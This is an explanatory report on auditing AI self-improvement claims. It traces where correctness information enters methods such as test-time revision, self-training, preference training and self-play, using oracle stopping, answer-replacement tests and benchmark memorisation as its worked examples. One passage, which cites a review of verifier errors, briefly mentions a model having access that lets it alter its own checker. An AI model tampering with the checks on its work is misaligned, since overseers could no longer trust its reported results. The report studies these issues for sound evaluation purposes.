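# Where the supervision signal comes from in AI self-improvement methods: how to audit a claim

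## What a self-improvement claim says, and what counts as supervision

Self-improvement methods use a language model's own outputs to improve its answers. The model may revise a draft, criticise it, compete with a copy of itself, or train on text it wrote earlier. Papers about these methods usually report scores before and after. An increase can suggest that the model improved by itself, but whether it did depends on where the information about right and wrong answers came from.

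*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the source of supervision can affect a result. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. The model answered each problem, then reviewed its answer and answered again up to twice. In one version, the researchers compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the revision as soon as the two matched. Accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. In the other version, the model had no key and had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. Accuracy fell to 74.7%. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key and fell to 41.8% without it.

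A little arithmetic from Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, explains the difference. A second pass repairs some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. If A is the initial accuracy, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and H the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H.

*Oracle stopping* ends a revision loop once the model's answer matches the answer key. This sets H to zero, because the model never revises a correct answer. The score cannot fall, and even a model that replaced its wrong answers with random guesses would probably score slightly higher. Huang and colleagues use the term *intrinsic self-correction* for revision in which the model has only the task and its own outputs.

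The claim in their title is now partly out of date. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found that unaided revision helped newer models. The clearest gains were on logic problems where a model can test a candidate answer against explicit constraints. On these, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.6% to 93.6%. Zhang's results are more mixed. Across 29 open models and three benchmarks, unaided revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 pairings of model and task. So "the model corrected itself" is sometimes true, and a reader has to find out which version of the experiment the researchers ran.

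### Four families of method

Revision at test time does not change the model's weights. The model produces an answer, reviews it and produces another, sometimes using a tool such as a code interpreter. The GSM8K experiment is an example.

In critique against written principles, people write a set of rules, and the model compares its drafts with the rules and revises the drafts. Developers can then train on the revised drafts, or on the model's judgments of which of two drafts follows the rules better. Anthropic's Constitutional AI is the best-known example.

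In self-play, copies of one model compete in a game, or one copy poses problems for another to solve. The training signal comes from the outcome, such as who won or whether a program ran.

The last family of methods trains a model on its own outputs. The model writes many answers, a filter keeps the good ones, and training makes similar answers more likely.

The families describe what a model does but don't specify where its feedback comes from. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) does sort early methods by feedback source, separating self-feedback from feedback from other models, tools or knowledge sources. Even this classification can obscure a source. The paper's table lists STaR, an early method of training on self-written reasoning, under feedback from the language model, although STaR uses labelled answers to filter that reasoning.

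### Signals, oracles and verifiers

A *supervision signal* is any information about which outputs are correct, or better than others, that influences what a method returns or what a model learns. This deliberately broad definition includes a human label, a failed unit test, a stronger model's opinion, a written rule and the model's judgment of its own work. It excludes a score that is only reported in a results table, but if researchers also use that score to choose which version of a model to publish, it counts because it has influenced the result.

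*Ground truth* is the known correct answer to a task, or a check that settles correctness, such as a full test suite for a program. An *oracle* is a component that consults ground truth while the method is running, not only in the final scoring. A *verifier* is anything that accepts or rejects an output, such as an answer key, a program executor, a proof checker, or a second copy of the model prompted to grade. Because a verifier may be an oracle or only a model's opinion, a reader learns very little from the word until the paper specifies what does the checking.

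*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) defines a *closed loop* strictly. The method receives only a base model and a set of prompts without answers, and the model has to produce everything else, including solutions, grades, feedback and preferences. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term for an automated loop. Its definition of self-improvement requires that the cycle run without continuing human annotation and that each round build on the last, but it explicitly allows teacher models, verifiers and reward models. Both usages are defensible, but a result obtained under the looser definition is not evidence for a claim made under the stricter one. An audit needs the strict definition because it limits the outside inputs to the starting model and the prompts.

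### The tools

*Supervised fine-tuning* continues a model's training on pairs of prompts and good answers, adjusting the weights to make those answers more probable. The procedure is the same whoever wrote the answers. If the model under training wrote them, whether it improves depends on the filter that selects which answers to train on.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* has the model write its own answers and rewards the ones that pass a check. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe. In that recipe, the model earns a reward of 10 for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, minus a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. Although the model writes all of the training text, the recipe uses roughly 30,000 prompts with ground-truth labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, lists the domains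 where such checks exist: mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games. It adds the usual warning that a program can pass its tests without being correct.

*Preference training* uses pairs of answers, with one in each pair marked as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced its simplest common form, DPO. For each pair, DPO measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, compared with a frozen reference model, and adjusts the weights to widen that difference. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round get the largest adjustments. In the original outline, people mark the pairs. Qi and colleagues use the same loss on pairs that the model marked itself, so readers can't tell who marked the pairs just from seeing "DPO" in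 a methods section. Rafailov and colleagues count even a written rubric as weak supervision from humans, and the critique family uses rubrics.

*Majority voting* needs no labels. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 solutions to each problem and returned the most frequent final answer, which raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. This works because mistakes tend to scatter over many different answers, while correct derivations reach the same one. (The arithmetic prompts did contain eight worked examples written by people, which are a small supervision signal.) If a model makes the same mistake most of the time, voting selects that mistake. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore treats agreement as a weak signal for ranking answers, with no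 guarantee of correctness. When a model is then trained as if the winning answer were correct, that answer is called a *pseudo-label*.

Two measures recur in the results. *Pass@1* is the chance that a single sample is correct, and *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If a model solves a problem on 20% of its tries and the tries are independent, its pass@10 on that problem is about 89%. But a user with ten answers and no answer key still has to pick one. Pass@k is the accuracy the model could reach if a perfect verifier chose among its k samples, and the gap between pass@1 and pass@k is the most that better selection could add.

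### Judging better than generating

A model with nothing but its own outputs to learn from can still improve if it can sort them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this into a measurement. They sample many answers to each problem, have a verifier score each answer, discard the low scorers, and compare what is left with what they started from. The *generation-verification gap* is

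gap = accuracy of the answers that pass − accuracy of all the answers.

When the same model writes and scores, the gap measures how much it can gain from its own judgement.

Suppose a model answers a problem 100 times and gets 40 answers right. Acting as its own verifier, it then accepts 30 of the 40 right answers and 20 of the 60 wrong ones. Accuracy is 40% across all the answers and 60% among the 50 accepted, so the gap is 20 points. If the model accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, however confident its verdicts sounded.

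To meet the requirement, a model must accept its own right answers at a higher rate than its wrong ones. This is often summarized as judging answers better than it produces them, which is slightly stricter than the definition. For example, suppose a model is right 90% of the time and, as a judge, accepts 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Its verdicts are correct only 70% of the time, but filtering still raises accuracy to about 95%. Song and colleagues name two further conditions. The answers must vary, because filtering cannot help if all samples are alike, and the training step must reproduce the filtered answers faithfully. One round of training then gains at least the gap minus whatever the training step loses.

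They measured the gap in open base models of that period, so the numbers are dated, but the pattern is still useful. The smallest models solved some maths problems but had no positive gap under nearly every verification method. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking a grid is much easier than filling it, only the largest models gained. Qwen-2 72B, which solved 8.8% of puzzles, had a gap of 17 points, while smaller models in the same family had practically none. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point at every size. Their explanation is that a model that never learned a fact can neither produce nor recognise it.

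Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, qualify the trivia result. They trained eight open models on invented facts and tracked when the models could recognise each fact and when they could produce it. Recognition came first, so a gap opened between the two abilities, and in most cases it later closed. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, with the stage depending on how much had been written about each. The gap therefore exists for facts a model has seen, but not often enough to produce. It is an imperfect basis for self-improvement, because models retrained on a changed fact gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct.

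The gap shrinks with repeated self-training. In Song and colleagues' maths experiments, it almost disappeared within two or three rounds, at about the same speed in small and large models. Pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, so the models gave their favoured answers more often while some rare correct answers disappeared, an effect called *sharpening*. One plausible contributor is that a model's ability to check answers does not keep up with its ability to generate them. With the verifier held fixed, Song and colleagues found smaller gaps for stronger generators, whose errors are harder to spot, and *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to generate better answers does not by itself improve its checking.

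### Why the source matters

A method that depends on answer keys can be used only on problems that have them, and this limit matters for forecasts of autonomous improvement. Yang and colleagues hope that people will start the system and the model will then improve by itself, possibly past human-level intelligence. But their looser definition allows outside teachers, which become scarce as models approach that level. As Song and colleagues point out, human labels may carry little information in domains where the model outperforms the people labelling, and a model at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from. Forecasts that extrapolate from gains on problems with known answers assume a continuing supply of such problems.

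An answer key covers only what somebody already knows, but a proof checker can verify a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before, and a program executor can run code that nobody has written before. Improvement in mathematics and programming could therefore go a long way on outside signals without a person in the loop. Improvement is harder to forecast in work with no such check, where the model would have to rely on its own judgement.

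How much a loop can improve a model using that judgement is an open empirical question. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), a sceptic's paper, describes a small experiment in which a learning loop had to recover a hidden rule. Closed self-training stayed nearly flat, while loops with independent verification ended about 45 percentage points higher. All of the loops agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so checking internal agreement would not have distinguished them. This was one artificial task, and closed loops do not always stay flat. On logic puzzles, Qi and colleagues raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 31.0% to 44.8% in a strict closed loop, compared with 53.3% when using ground truth.

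The source of the supervision signal also matters for oversight. People who expect to rely on AI systems for work that nobody can check in detail want those systems to catch their own errors. A result obtained with oracle stopping is no evidence that they can, because comparison with the answer key identified the errors and the model only supplied new attempts.

A self-improvement method can still legitimately use outside information. For revision at test time, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, ask whether the information would be available in real use. A code interpreter or a search engine would be, but the correct answer would not, since anyone who had it would have little reason to ask the model. Labels used in training pass this test because the finished model works without them. They limit only what its developers can claim about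 how it improved.

*CARE* (2026), a training loop for customer-service agents, shows that a paper can easily disclose its outside supervision. An outside frontier model diagnoses the agent's failures, engineers repair faults outside the agent's model, and a person approves each new version. The developers chose this arrangement because a model that diagnosed its own failures would reinforce its own errors. They describe the result as "self-improving in its weights and training experience, not autonomous".

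## Listing every point where correctness information enters

CARE discloses its outside inputs. For most methods, a reader has to collect them from the methods section, the appendices and the code. The reader can then list them in a *signal inventory*, a table of every point where information about correctness enters the method, with its source and amount.

The sentence disclosing that a method uses correct answers can be easy to miss. *Better, Faster* (2026), which presents a self-improvement method for reasoning models, calls its training problems an "unlabeled dataset", but states in an appendix that the method assumes access to their ground-truth answers. The appendix also reports results for a version that uses the model's majority answer instead of the true one. Only this version fits the word "unlabeled". It gained 6.14% on average, slightly less than the version with the true answers,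 so the method does work without labels.

### State the claim and the permitted inputs

The auditor first rewrites a vague claim, such as "The model teaches itself mathematics", as one sentence that an experiment could contradict. The sentence specifies the starting model, what the procedure receives, the information it does not use and the measured change: "Starting from model M and 256 problems without answers, the procedure raises accuracy on 500 test problems from 40% to 52%, using no other information about which answers are correct."

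The next step is to decide which inputs are permitted before studying the method, because an input is easier to excuse once its role looks small. A closed-loop claim permits only the starting model and unlabelled prompts, and the exact starting model matters. Qi and colleagues began with instruction-tuned models because they needed one model that could both follow instructions and judge solutions reliably. Instruction tuning draws on examples and judgements from people or other models, so their results concern how far a model tuned this way can go alone. A raw pretrained model might do worse.

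### Follow the method from data to score

Correctness information can enter through the seed data, prompts, sampling, filtering, reward, stopping rule, checkpoint choice or scoring. An audit needs to cover all of these, not just the reward, because a method that drops one source of supervision often adds another. In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) write that successive training methods have "relocated rather than removed" outside supervision. Supervised fine-tuning needs reference solutions, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs correct answers. Distillation, in which one model learns to match another's token-by-token predictions, needs a stronger teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher and the learner are copies of one model, but the teacher usually has a correct solution in its prompt.

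In one self-improvement method, people supply only topic names, and the model writes problems, reasoning and answers about them. It keeps a problem only if it reaches the same answer again in a fresh context and after rewording the question, and it drops problems that the learner already answers consistently. A name such as "Abstract Algebra" contains no information about which answer is right, so it is not a supervision signal. But it is also the name of a subject in the multiple-choice exam MMLU, on which Google's Gemma 4 E2B gained 10.2 points with this method. An inventory should therefore list the topic names as an outside input about the task.

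Seed data can carry correctness information even when it doesn't include answers. If researchers kept only the problems that a model solves some of the time, they needed the answers to identify those problems. Prompts can contain worked examples, hints or a grading rubric. Sampling usually adds no correctness information, unless the program keeps drawing attempts until one matches the answer key. For filtering, an auditor needs to know how the method decides which outputs it keeps.

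The reward needs separate entries for the answer key and for the program that compares answers with it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and found that errors enter in four places: the reference answers, the extraction and settings of the check, the checker itself, and any access that lets the model alter the checker. In one audit it cites, four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites mathematically equivalent to the reference answer. Two methods that use the same answer key can therefore train models on quite different signals.

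Stopping covers the end of a revision loop and the end of training. Checkpoint choice covers any selection among saved versions of the model. Scoring needs to be listed as supervision only if a score affects the method, for example when researchers change a setting after seeing it.

For each point, the auditor records where the correctness information comes from, how much there is, and whether it would exist when someone uses the method on a new problem.

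### Replace the correct answers with wrong ones

Written descriptions can be incomplete, so an auditor needs to test the inventory by replacing the correct answers with wrong ones everywhere except in the final scoring, then running the method again. If the returned outputs or the trained weights change, the answers were supervision. This test is similar to a condition in computer security called noninterference, which requires that changing a secret input doesn't change anything the public can observe.

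If the answer key were wrong in the GSM8K experiment by Huang and colleagues, the oracle-stopping loop would no longer stop at correct answers, so the returned answers would change. The version that used the key only for scoring would still return the same answers.

The test compares outputs or weights because the answers can influence a model without changing its scores much. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), researchers replaced a growing share of the training answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% replaced, test scores in most settings stayed close to those from clean data. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with as many as 70% replaced, while Llama models got worse on the same subjects at 50% and above.

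The replacement answers also have to be wrong, which is hard to ensure. An earlier study trained a model on supposedly incorrect answers and reported that its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, was within 5% of that from training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, inspected 20 of those answers and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the checker had rejected a correct answer because its format differed. Zhu and Kang then removed 16.4% of the data using GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker, a GPT-5 judge and manual inspection. Training on the remaining incorrect answers gave accuracy 8–10% below training on correct ones, and no better than rewarding the model for putting its answer in a box.

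The result also depends on the kind of wrong answer used. A model can easily learn to repeat its own common mistakes. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, using random numbers as answers lowered accuracy below that of the starting model. An auditor who only wants to know whether the answers had any influence can use either kind.

Both runs need the same random seeds. Hardware can still introduce small differences, so running the original method twice shows how much results vary without any replacement. A result can also stay unchanged by chance, for instance if two different sets of answers favour the same checkpoint, so trying several sets is worthwhile. Replacing the answers at one point at a time shows which entries in the inventory matter.

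The test finds answer keys and anything derived from them, but it misses a stronger model that grades from its own knowledge without the key. The equivalent test for such a judge is to reverse or shuffle its verdicts.

### A constructed example

Suppose a paper makes the claim about model M quoted earlier. The researchers take 256 problems from a textbook and put four worked examples in the prompt. M writes eight solutions to each problem. A script keeps the roughly 30% of solutions whose final answer matches the textbook's. M ranks the remaining solutions by clarity, and the researchers train it on the highest-ranked ones. They make five passes through the data and save a checkpoint after each. They report the checkpoint that scores highest on the 500 test problems.

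| Point | What enters | Source | Amount of correctness information | Would it exist in real use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed data | 256 problems without answers | Textbook | None | Yes |
| Prompts | Worked examples | Researchers | 4 solutions | Yes |
| Sampling | Nothing | Model M | None | Yes |
| Filtering | Right/wrong verdicts | Textbook answers | 2,048 verdicts | No, but the finished model does not need it |
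| Reward | Ranking by clarity | Model M | None from outside | Yes |
| Stopping | A fixed limit of five passes | Researchers | None | Yes |
| Checkpoint choice | Test scores of five versions | Test answers | One choice among five | No, but the finished model does not need it |
| Scoring | Final accuracy | Test answers | 500 answers | No, but scoring may use it |

The reward adds no outside information about correctness, so a reader who checked only the reward would accept the claim. Replacing the textbook answers would change which solutions pass the filter, and therefore the weights. Replacing the test answers used to choose a checkpoint would not change the five checkpoints, but it might change which one the researchers report.

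The words "no other information" make the claim false. To be accurate, it would need to mention that M trained on its own solutions after a script had checked them against 256 known answers, that the prompt contained four worked examples, and that the reported checkpoint was chosen using test scores.

### How much information enters

Converting the amounts to bits makes them comparable. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a solution passes the check with probability p, the verdict carries

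H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A pass/fail verdict carries about 0.88 bits of information at a pass rate of 30%. At that rate, 8 samples on each of 256 problems give 2,048 verdicts, which carry about 1,800 bits in total. A more predictable verdict carries less information, only 0.08 bits at a pass rate of 1%. Choosing one of five checkpoints carries log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

The 1,800-bit figure is an upper limit that treats the verdicts as independent. In the example, two solutions with the same final answer must get the same verdict. If each problem has one right answer, the eight verdicts can show at most which of eight different answers is right, or that none is. These nine possibilities give at most 3.2 bits per problem, or about 810 bits in total. Unit tests for programs have no such limit, because eight different programs can pass or fail in any combination.

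Bits measure how much a method could have learned about the answers, which can be very different from how much its score improved. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a single labelled problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. Training on one such problem raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model, from 36.0% to 73.6%, which matched training on 1,209 problems. Another problem that worked well, about wind pressure on a sail, had the labelled answer 12.8, which the model gave in 6.3% of its attempts before training. The label therefore provided about 4 bits of information. Training checked about a thousand attempts at every step, but once the answer is known, further checks add no information about it.

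An inventory of this experiment would also include the choice of problem. The researchers first trained on all 1,209 labelled problems and ranked them by how much the model's accuracy on each varied. Picking one problem out of 1,209 carries up to 10 bits of information, more than the label itself. The choice probably mattered little, since almost every problem they tried gave an improvement of roughly 30% or more. Some of the gain came from learning the expected answer format. The score rose by 27.4 points even when they dropped the reward and used only a training term that encourages varied outputs and carries no information about correctness.

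*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a similar effect with rewards set by coin tosses. The researchers trained a model on random token strings, once with an instruction to solve a maths problem and once without it, and the results differed sharply. In their account, the instruction can prompt maths behaviour that the model has already learned, and some of the random updates then reinforce that behaviour.

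A speculative essay, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), offers a plausible reason why a few bits can have a large effect. Pretraining provides information about every token, but most tokens have little to do with whether a solution succeeds. A reward may provide only one bit for a whole solution, but that bit is about success. If pretraining has already brought the model close to solving a task, a small number of such bits can be enough, though they would not be enough to teach it a language from nothing. An inventory of sources therefore cannot show how much of a gain each one explains. Measuring that requires an experiment that removes the source.

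### Three existing classifications

Kamoi and colleagues classify methods that revise answers at test time. They call a method *unrealistic* if it fails their test of real use. A realistic method is *fair* if the first attempt was as good as the available resources allowed, and *unfair* if the revision had help that could easily have improved the first attempt. Intrinsic self-correction counts as fair.

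*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) classifies training rewards that need no ground-truth labels. *Intrinsic* rewards come from the model's confidence or from agreement among its answers. *External* rewards come from unlabelled text or from a procedure that checks answers, such as a program executor or a proof checker. He, Zuo and colleagues call both kinds unsupervised, but they expect external rewards to scale further because the model's existing knowledge does not limit them.

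Qi and colleagues ask whether a method uses supervision (labels or reward models) and whether it uses an environment (external tools). A strict closed loop uses neither.

| Source | Kamoi and colleagues | He and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Unrealistic during revision | Supervised, so outside the scheme | Oracle supervision |
| Program executor | Fair | External but unsupervised | Environment, so not a closed loop |
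| Search engine used only for revision | Unfair | Not classified | Environment, so not a closed loop |
| Majority vote of the model's own answers | A baseline, not revision | Intrinsic | Allowed in a closed loop |

The differences follow from the papers' purposes. Kamoi and colleagues want a fair comparison between first and revised answers, He and colleagues want training that can continue when human labels run out, and Qi and colleagues want to isolate what the model can supply. He and colleagues also use "intrinsic" more narrowly, to describe only the reward, so a method with an intrinsic reward may still use labels to choose its checkpoint.

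### Disputed cases

These classifications differ most clearly on program executors. In Absolute Zero, a self-play method, a model writes coding tasks and solves them, while an executor confirms that the tasks are valid and checks the answers. Qi and colleagues correctly classify the method as using an environment, and He and colleagues are also correct that it needs no human-labelled problems or human-written solutions.

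A code executor's verdicts are a supervision signal, because reversing them would change the trained model. Training on them could still be called self-improvement, since an executor applies the rules of a programming language, contains no list of answers, and is available to any programmer. The argument against is that the verdicts come from outside the model, which could not obtain them in a field without such a tool. The model can have improved without human labels, but it still relied on outside feedback.

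An inventory should also record who wrote the tests that the executor runs. A human-written test suite contains a person's knowledge of what the program should do. If a model writes the tests, that information comes from the model and may be less reliable. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote for software repairs rejected the correct repair. Similarly, a proof checker establishes that a proof supports a formal statement, but somebody still has to make sure that the statement expresses the intended problem.

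For search engines, Kamoi and colleagues' objection is easily met by giving the first attempt the same access to search. Any remaining gain then comes from the revision. On public benchmarks, a search may also find the answers, because websites sometimes publish the problems together with official solutions. Such a page works as an answer key, which a person with a new question would not have. The auditor therefore has to check what the search returned.

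Rewards from web text raise the same issue. He and colleagues classify as unsupervised a method that collects questions and answers from the web and turns them into multiple-choice problems. Nobody labelled the problems for the training run, but people wrote the answers, and replacing those answers would change the model. An inventory should list them as an answer key from the web.

Information in the pretrained weights is the hardest to classify. Much of a language model's information about correctness comes from text that people wrote. If all of it counted as supervision, no language model could improve without supervision, and the term would not help distinguish between methods. Naming the starting model as a permitted input avoids this problem, but the weights may also contain answers to the test.

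Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for memorized answers by showing models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly without seeing the full question. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen could not reproduce the missing text of any problem in LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark. When the researchers trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards brought steady improvement. They concluded that the gains other studies had seen with random rewards came mainly from memorized answers.

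*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation. It used a training set with no known contamination and attributes the effect of random rewards to clipping, which limits the size of each training update and can make a model more confident in what it already tends to do. Clipping may well contribute, but a clean training set does not rule out memorised test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also found a small gain on LiveMathBench, where the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. This suggests that the model had learned the answer format. There is good evidence that Qwen2.5 models memorised MATH-500, but memorisation probably does not explain every gain from uninformative rewards.

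The answer-replacement test cannot detect remembered answers because it leaves the starting weights unchanged. Testing the model on truncated problems can reveal them, and using a test written after the model's release avoids most of the risk. The jump from 36.0% to 73.6% with one labelled problem also came from a Qwen2.5 model on MATH-500, so remembered answers may account for part of it. However, Wang and colleagues also saw substantial gains with a Llama model.

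## Checking test-time revision for stopping on the known answer

Test-time revision is the easiest of the four families to audit. The weights stay fixed, so information about correctness can enter only through the prompts, the feedback or the rule that ends the loop. In the simplest version, a prompt asks the model to find problems with its answer, and the model writes its own feedback and then answers again. An auditor should first read the stopping rule, which determines whether there is another round.

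### Repairs and damage

Without the answer key, revision has to repair more answers than it damages. As before, A is the accuracy of the first answers, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and H the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy rises only if

(1 − A) × R > A × H.

Suppose a model gets 76 of 100 questions right, and a round of revision repairs 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. On average, the model gains 4.8 right answers and loses 7.6, so accuracy falls to 73.2%. If the loop instead stops whenever an answer matches the answer key, no right answers are spoiled and accuracy rises to 80.8%. The model repairs the same share of wrong answers in both cases, so the 7.6-point difference comes entirely from using the key.

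The condition gets harder to meet as the model gets better. It is equivalent to R/H > A/(1 − A), so a model that starts at 76% accuracy must be more than three times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At 95%, it must be more than 19 times as likely. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in materials science, revision spoiled 342 right answers and repaired 233 wrong ones across five models that answer without a long reasoning phase. The loss was larger on easy questions (2.6%), where there were more right answers to spoil, than on hard ones (1.1%). In about 70% of the spoiled cases, the model had identified a problem that did not exist.

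Further rounds widen the difference between the two setups. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) assumes that the model sees only its latest answer, so that its chances of repairing or spoiling a given answer stay the same in every round. Then

new accuracy = (1 − H) × old accuracy + R × (1 − old accuracy).

Repeating this step moves accuracy towards R/(R + H), whatever the starting accuracy. In the example, that limit is 66.7%. With oracle stopping, H is zero, so the limit is 100% as long as R is above zero. Real questions differ in difficulty, so benchmark averages will not follow the formula exactly. Still, the size of an oracle-stopped gain depends partly on how many rounds the researchers allowed, and a score that rises every round is a good reason to check whether the code uses the answer key.

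The most useful thing a paper can report is how many wrong answers revision corrected and how many correct answers it made wrong. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) proposed this split. A single before-and-after score shows only the net change.

### How RCI and Reflexion used the answers

Two methods from March 2023 made revision popular, and both used known answers in some of their experiments.

In *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023) introduced Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI). They had GPT-3.5 answer questions from eight reasoning benchmarks, then criticise and improve its answers for at most two rounds. The loop stopped once the output matched the correct answer. They disclosed this in the main text and again in an appendix, where they describe the correct answer as another source of feedback. When they ran the loop without the correct answers,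 accuracy fell on seven of the eight benchmarks. But the caption of the main results table credits RCI with better reasoning on all eight and does not mention that the loop used the correct answers, so a reader who skims the tables will be misled.

The same paper contains a loop with a legitimate stopping rule. In its computer tasks, such as filling in web forms, the agent rewrites an instruction up to three times, stopping once the instruction has a format that the computer can execute. Software can check the format in ordinary use, and an instruction that passes may still be the wrong one. An audit therefore has to cover each experiment in a paper separately.

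*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a memory in which the agent writes a short note on what went wrong after each failed attempt. It reads its notes before trying again. One experiment used 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Between attempts, a program compared the agent's answer with the reference answer and sent the agent a pass or fail result. The agent retried each failed question until it succeeded or had failed three times in a row. GPT-4, with the relevant passages in its prompt, improved from 68% to 80% accuracy.

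Shinn and colleagues write that the method helped the agent correct mistakes "without access to the ground truth answer". This is accurate in that the agent never saw the text of the answer, but after every attempt it was told whether it was right, based on the ground truth. Kamoi and colleagues therefore class this experiment, along with RCI's reasoning tests, as unrealistic.

The notes seem to have helped. Agents without them also retried their failed questions but solved none. In a separate comparison, writing notes added 8 points over showing the agent only its previous attempt. These results are evidence that a model can make good use of being told it failed, but not that it could have noticed the failure on its own.

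### Random guesses with the same answer key

Huang and colleagues, whose GSM8K result opened this report, tried to reproduce these gains and then repeated the test without the answer key. They mostly kept the original prompts, allowed at most two rounds, and tested GPT-3.5 on the full question sets and GPT-4 on samples of 100 or 200 questions. The table shows their results beside those of Kim and colleagues.

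| Study and model | Benchmark | First answer | Revised, stopping on the key | Revised, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 78.0% | 85.4% | 72.8% |
| | CommonSenseQA | 64.6% | 68.1% | 46.1% |
| Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
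| | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

In every row, accuracy rises when the answer key is used to decide when to stop revising and falls when it isn't. The biggest fall is GPT-3.5's on CommonSenseQA, to 38.1% after one round, with a slight recovery in the second. The first round must have changed at least about half of the right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues explain that the wrong options in this benchmark tend to look relevant, and that asking the model to find problems may push it towards one of them.

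They then asked how much of the oracle-stopped gain required a language model. Each CommonSenseQA question has five options, so four remain when the first answer is wrong, and two different random guesses among them will include the right one half the time. GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong, so guessing twice and stopping when a guess matched the answer key would recover 12.1 points and reach 87.9%. Revision by GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%, a gain of 13.9 points. Random guessing could therefore have produced nearly all of that gain. For GPT-4, guessing twice would have reached 91.0%, compared with 85.5% for revision, presumably because GPT-4 often kept its wrong answer. Four guesses would bring either model to 100% because they would cover every remaining option.

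Open-ended questions have no short list of options to guess from, so the equivalent baseline is repeated sampling. In each round, the auditor can sample a fresh answer without showing the model its earlier work, and stop as before when an answer matches the key. With a first answer and two more tries, the resulting accuracy is pass@3, the share of questions for which at least one of three independent answers is correct. If revision that stops on the known answer does not beat the same model's pass@3, the criticism contributed nothing measurable, and the gain came from having three tries and a key to identify the correct one.

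### The same amount of computation

Even with the answer key removed, a gain may still not come from self-criticism, because revision also uses more computation than a single answer. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, each round of review takes two extra calls to the model, one for the feedback and one for the new answer, so two rounds take five calls in total, including the first answer. A fair comparison would be a simpler method that uses the same number of calls, such as a majority vote over five independent answers.

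Huang and colleagues made this comparison for multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers before answering again. On GSM8K, debate scored 83.0% and majority voting scored 88.2%, each with nine responses. Neither method used the answer key. Debate did improve on a single answer, but much of that improvement may have come from choosing among several answers, which voting does better and with less computation.

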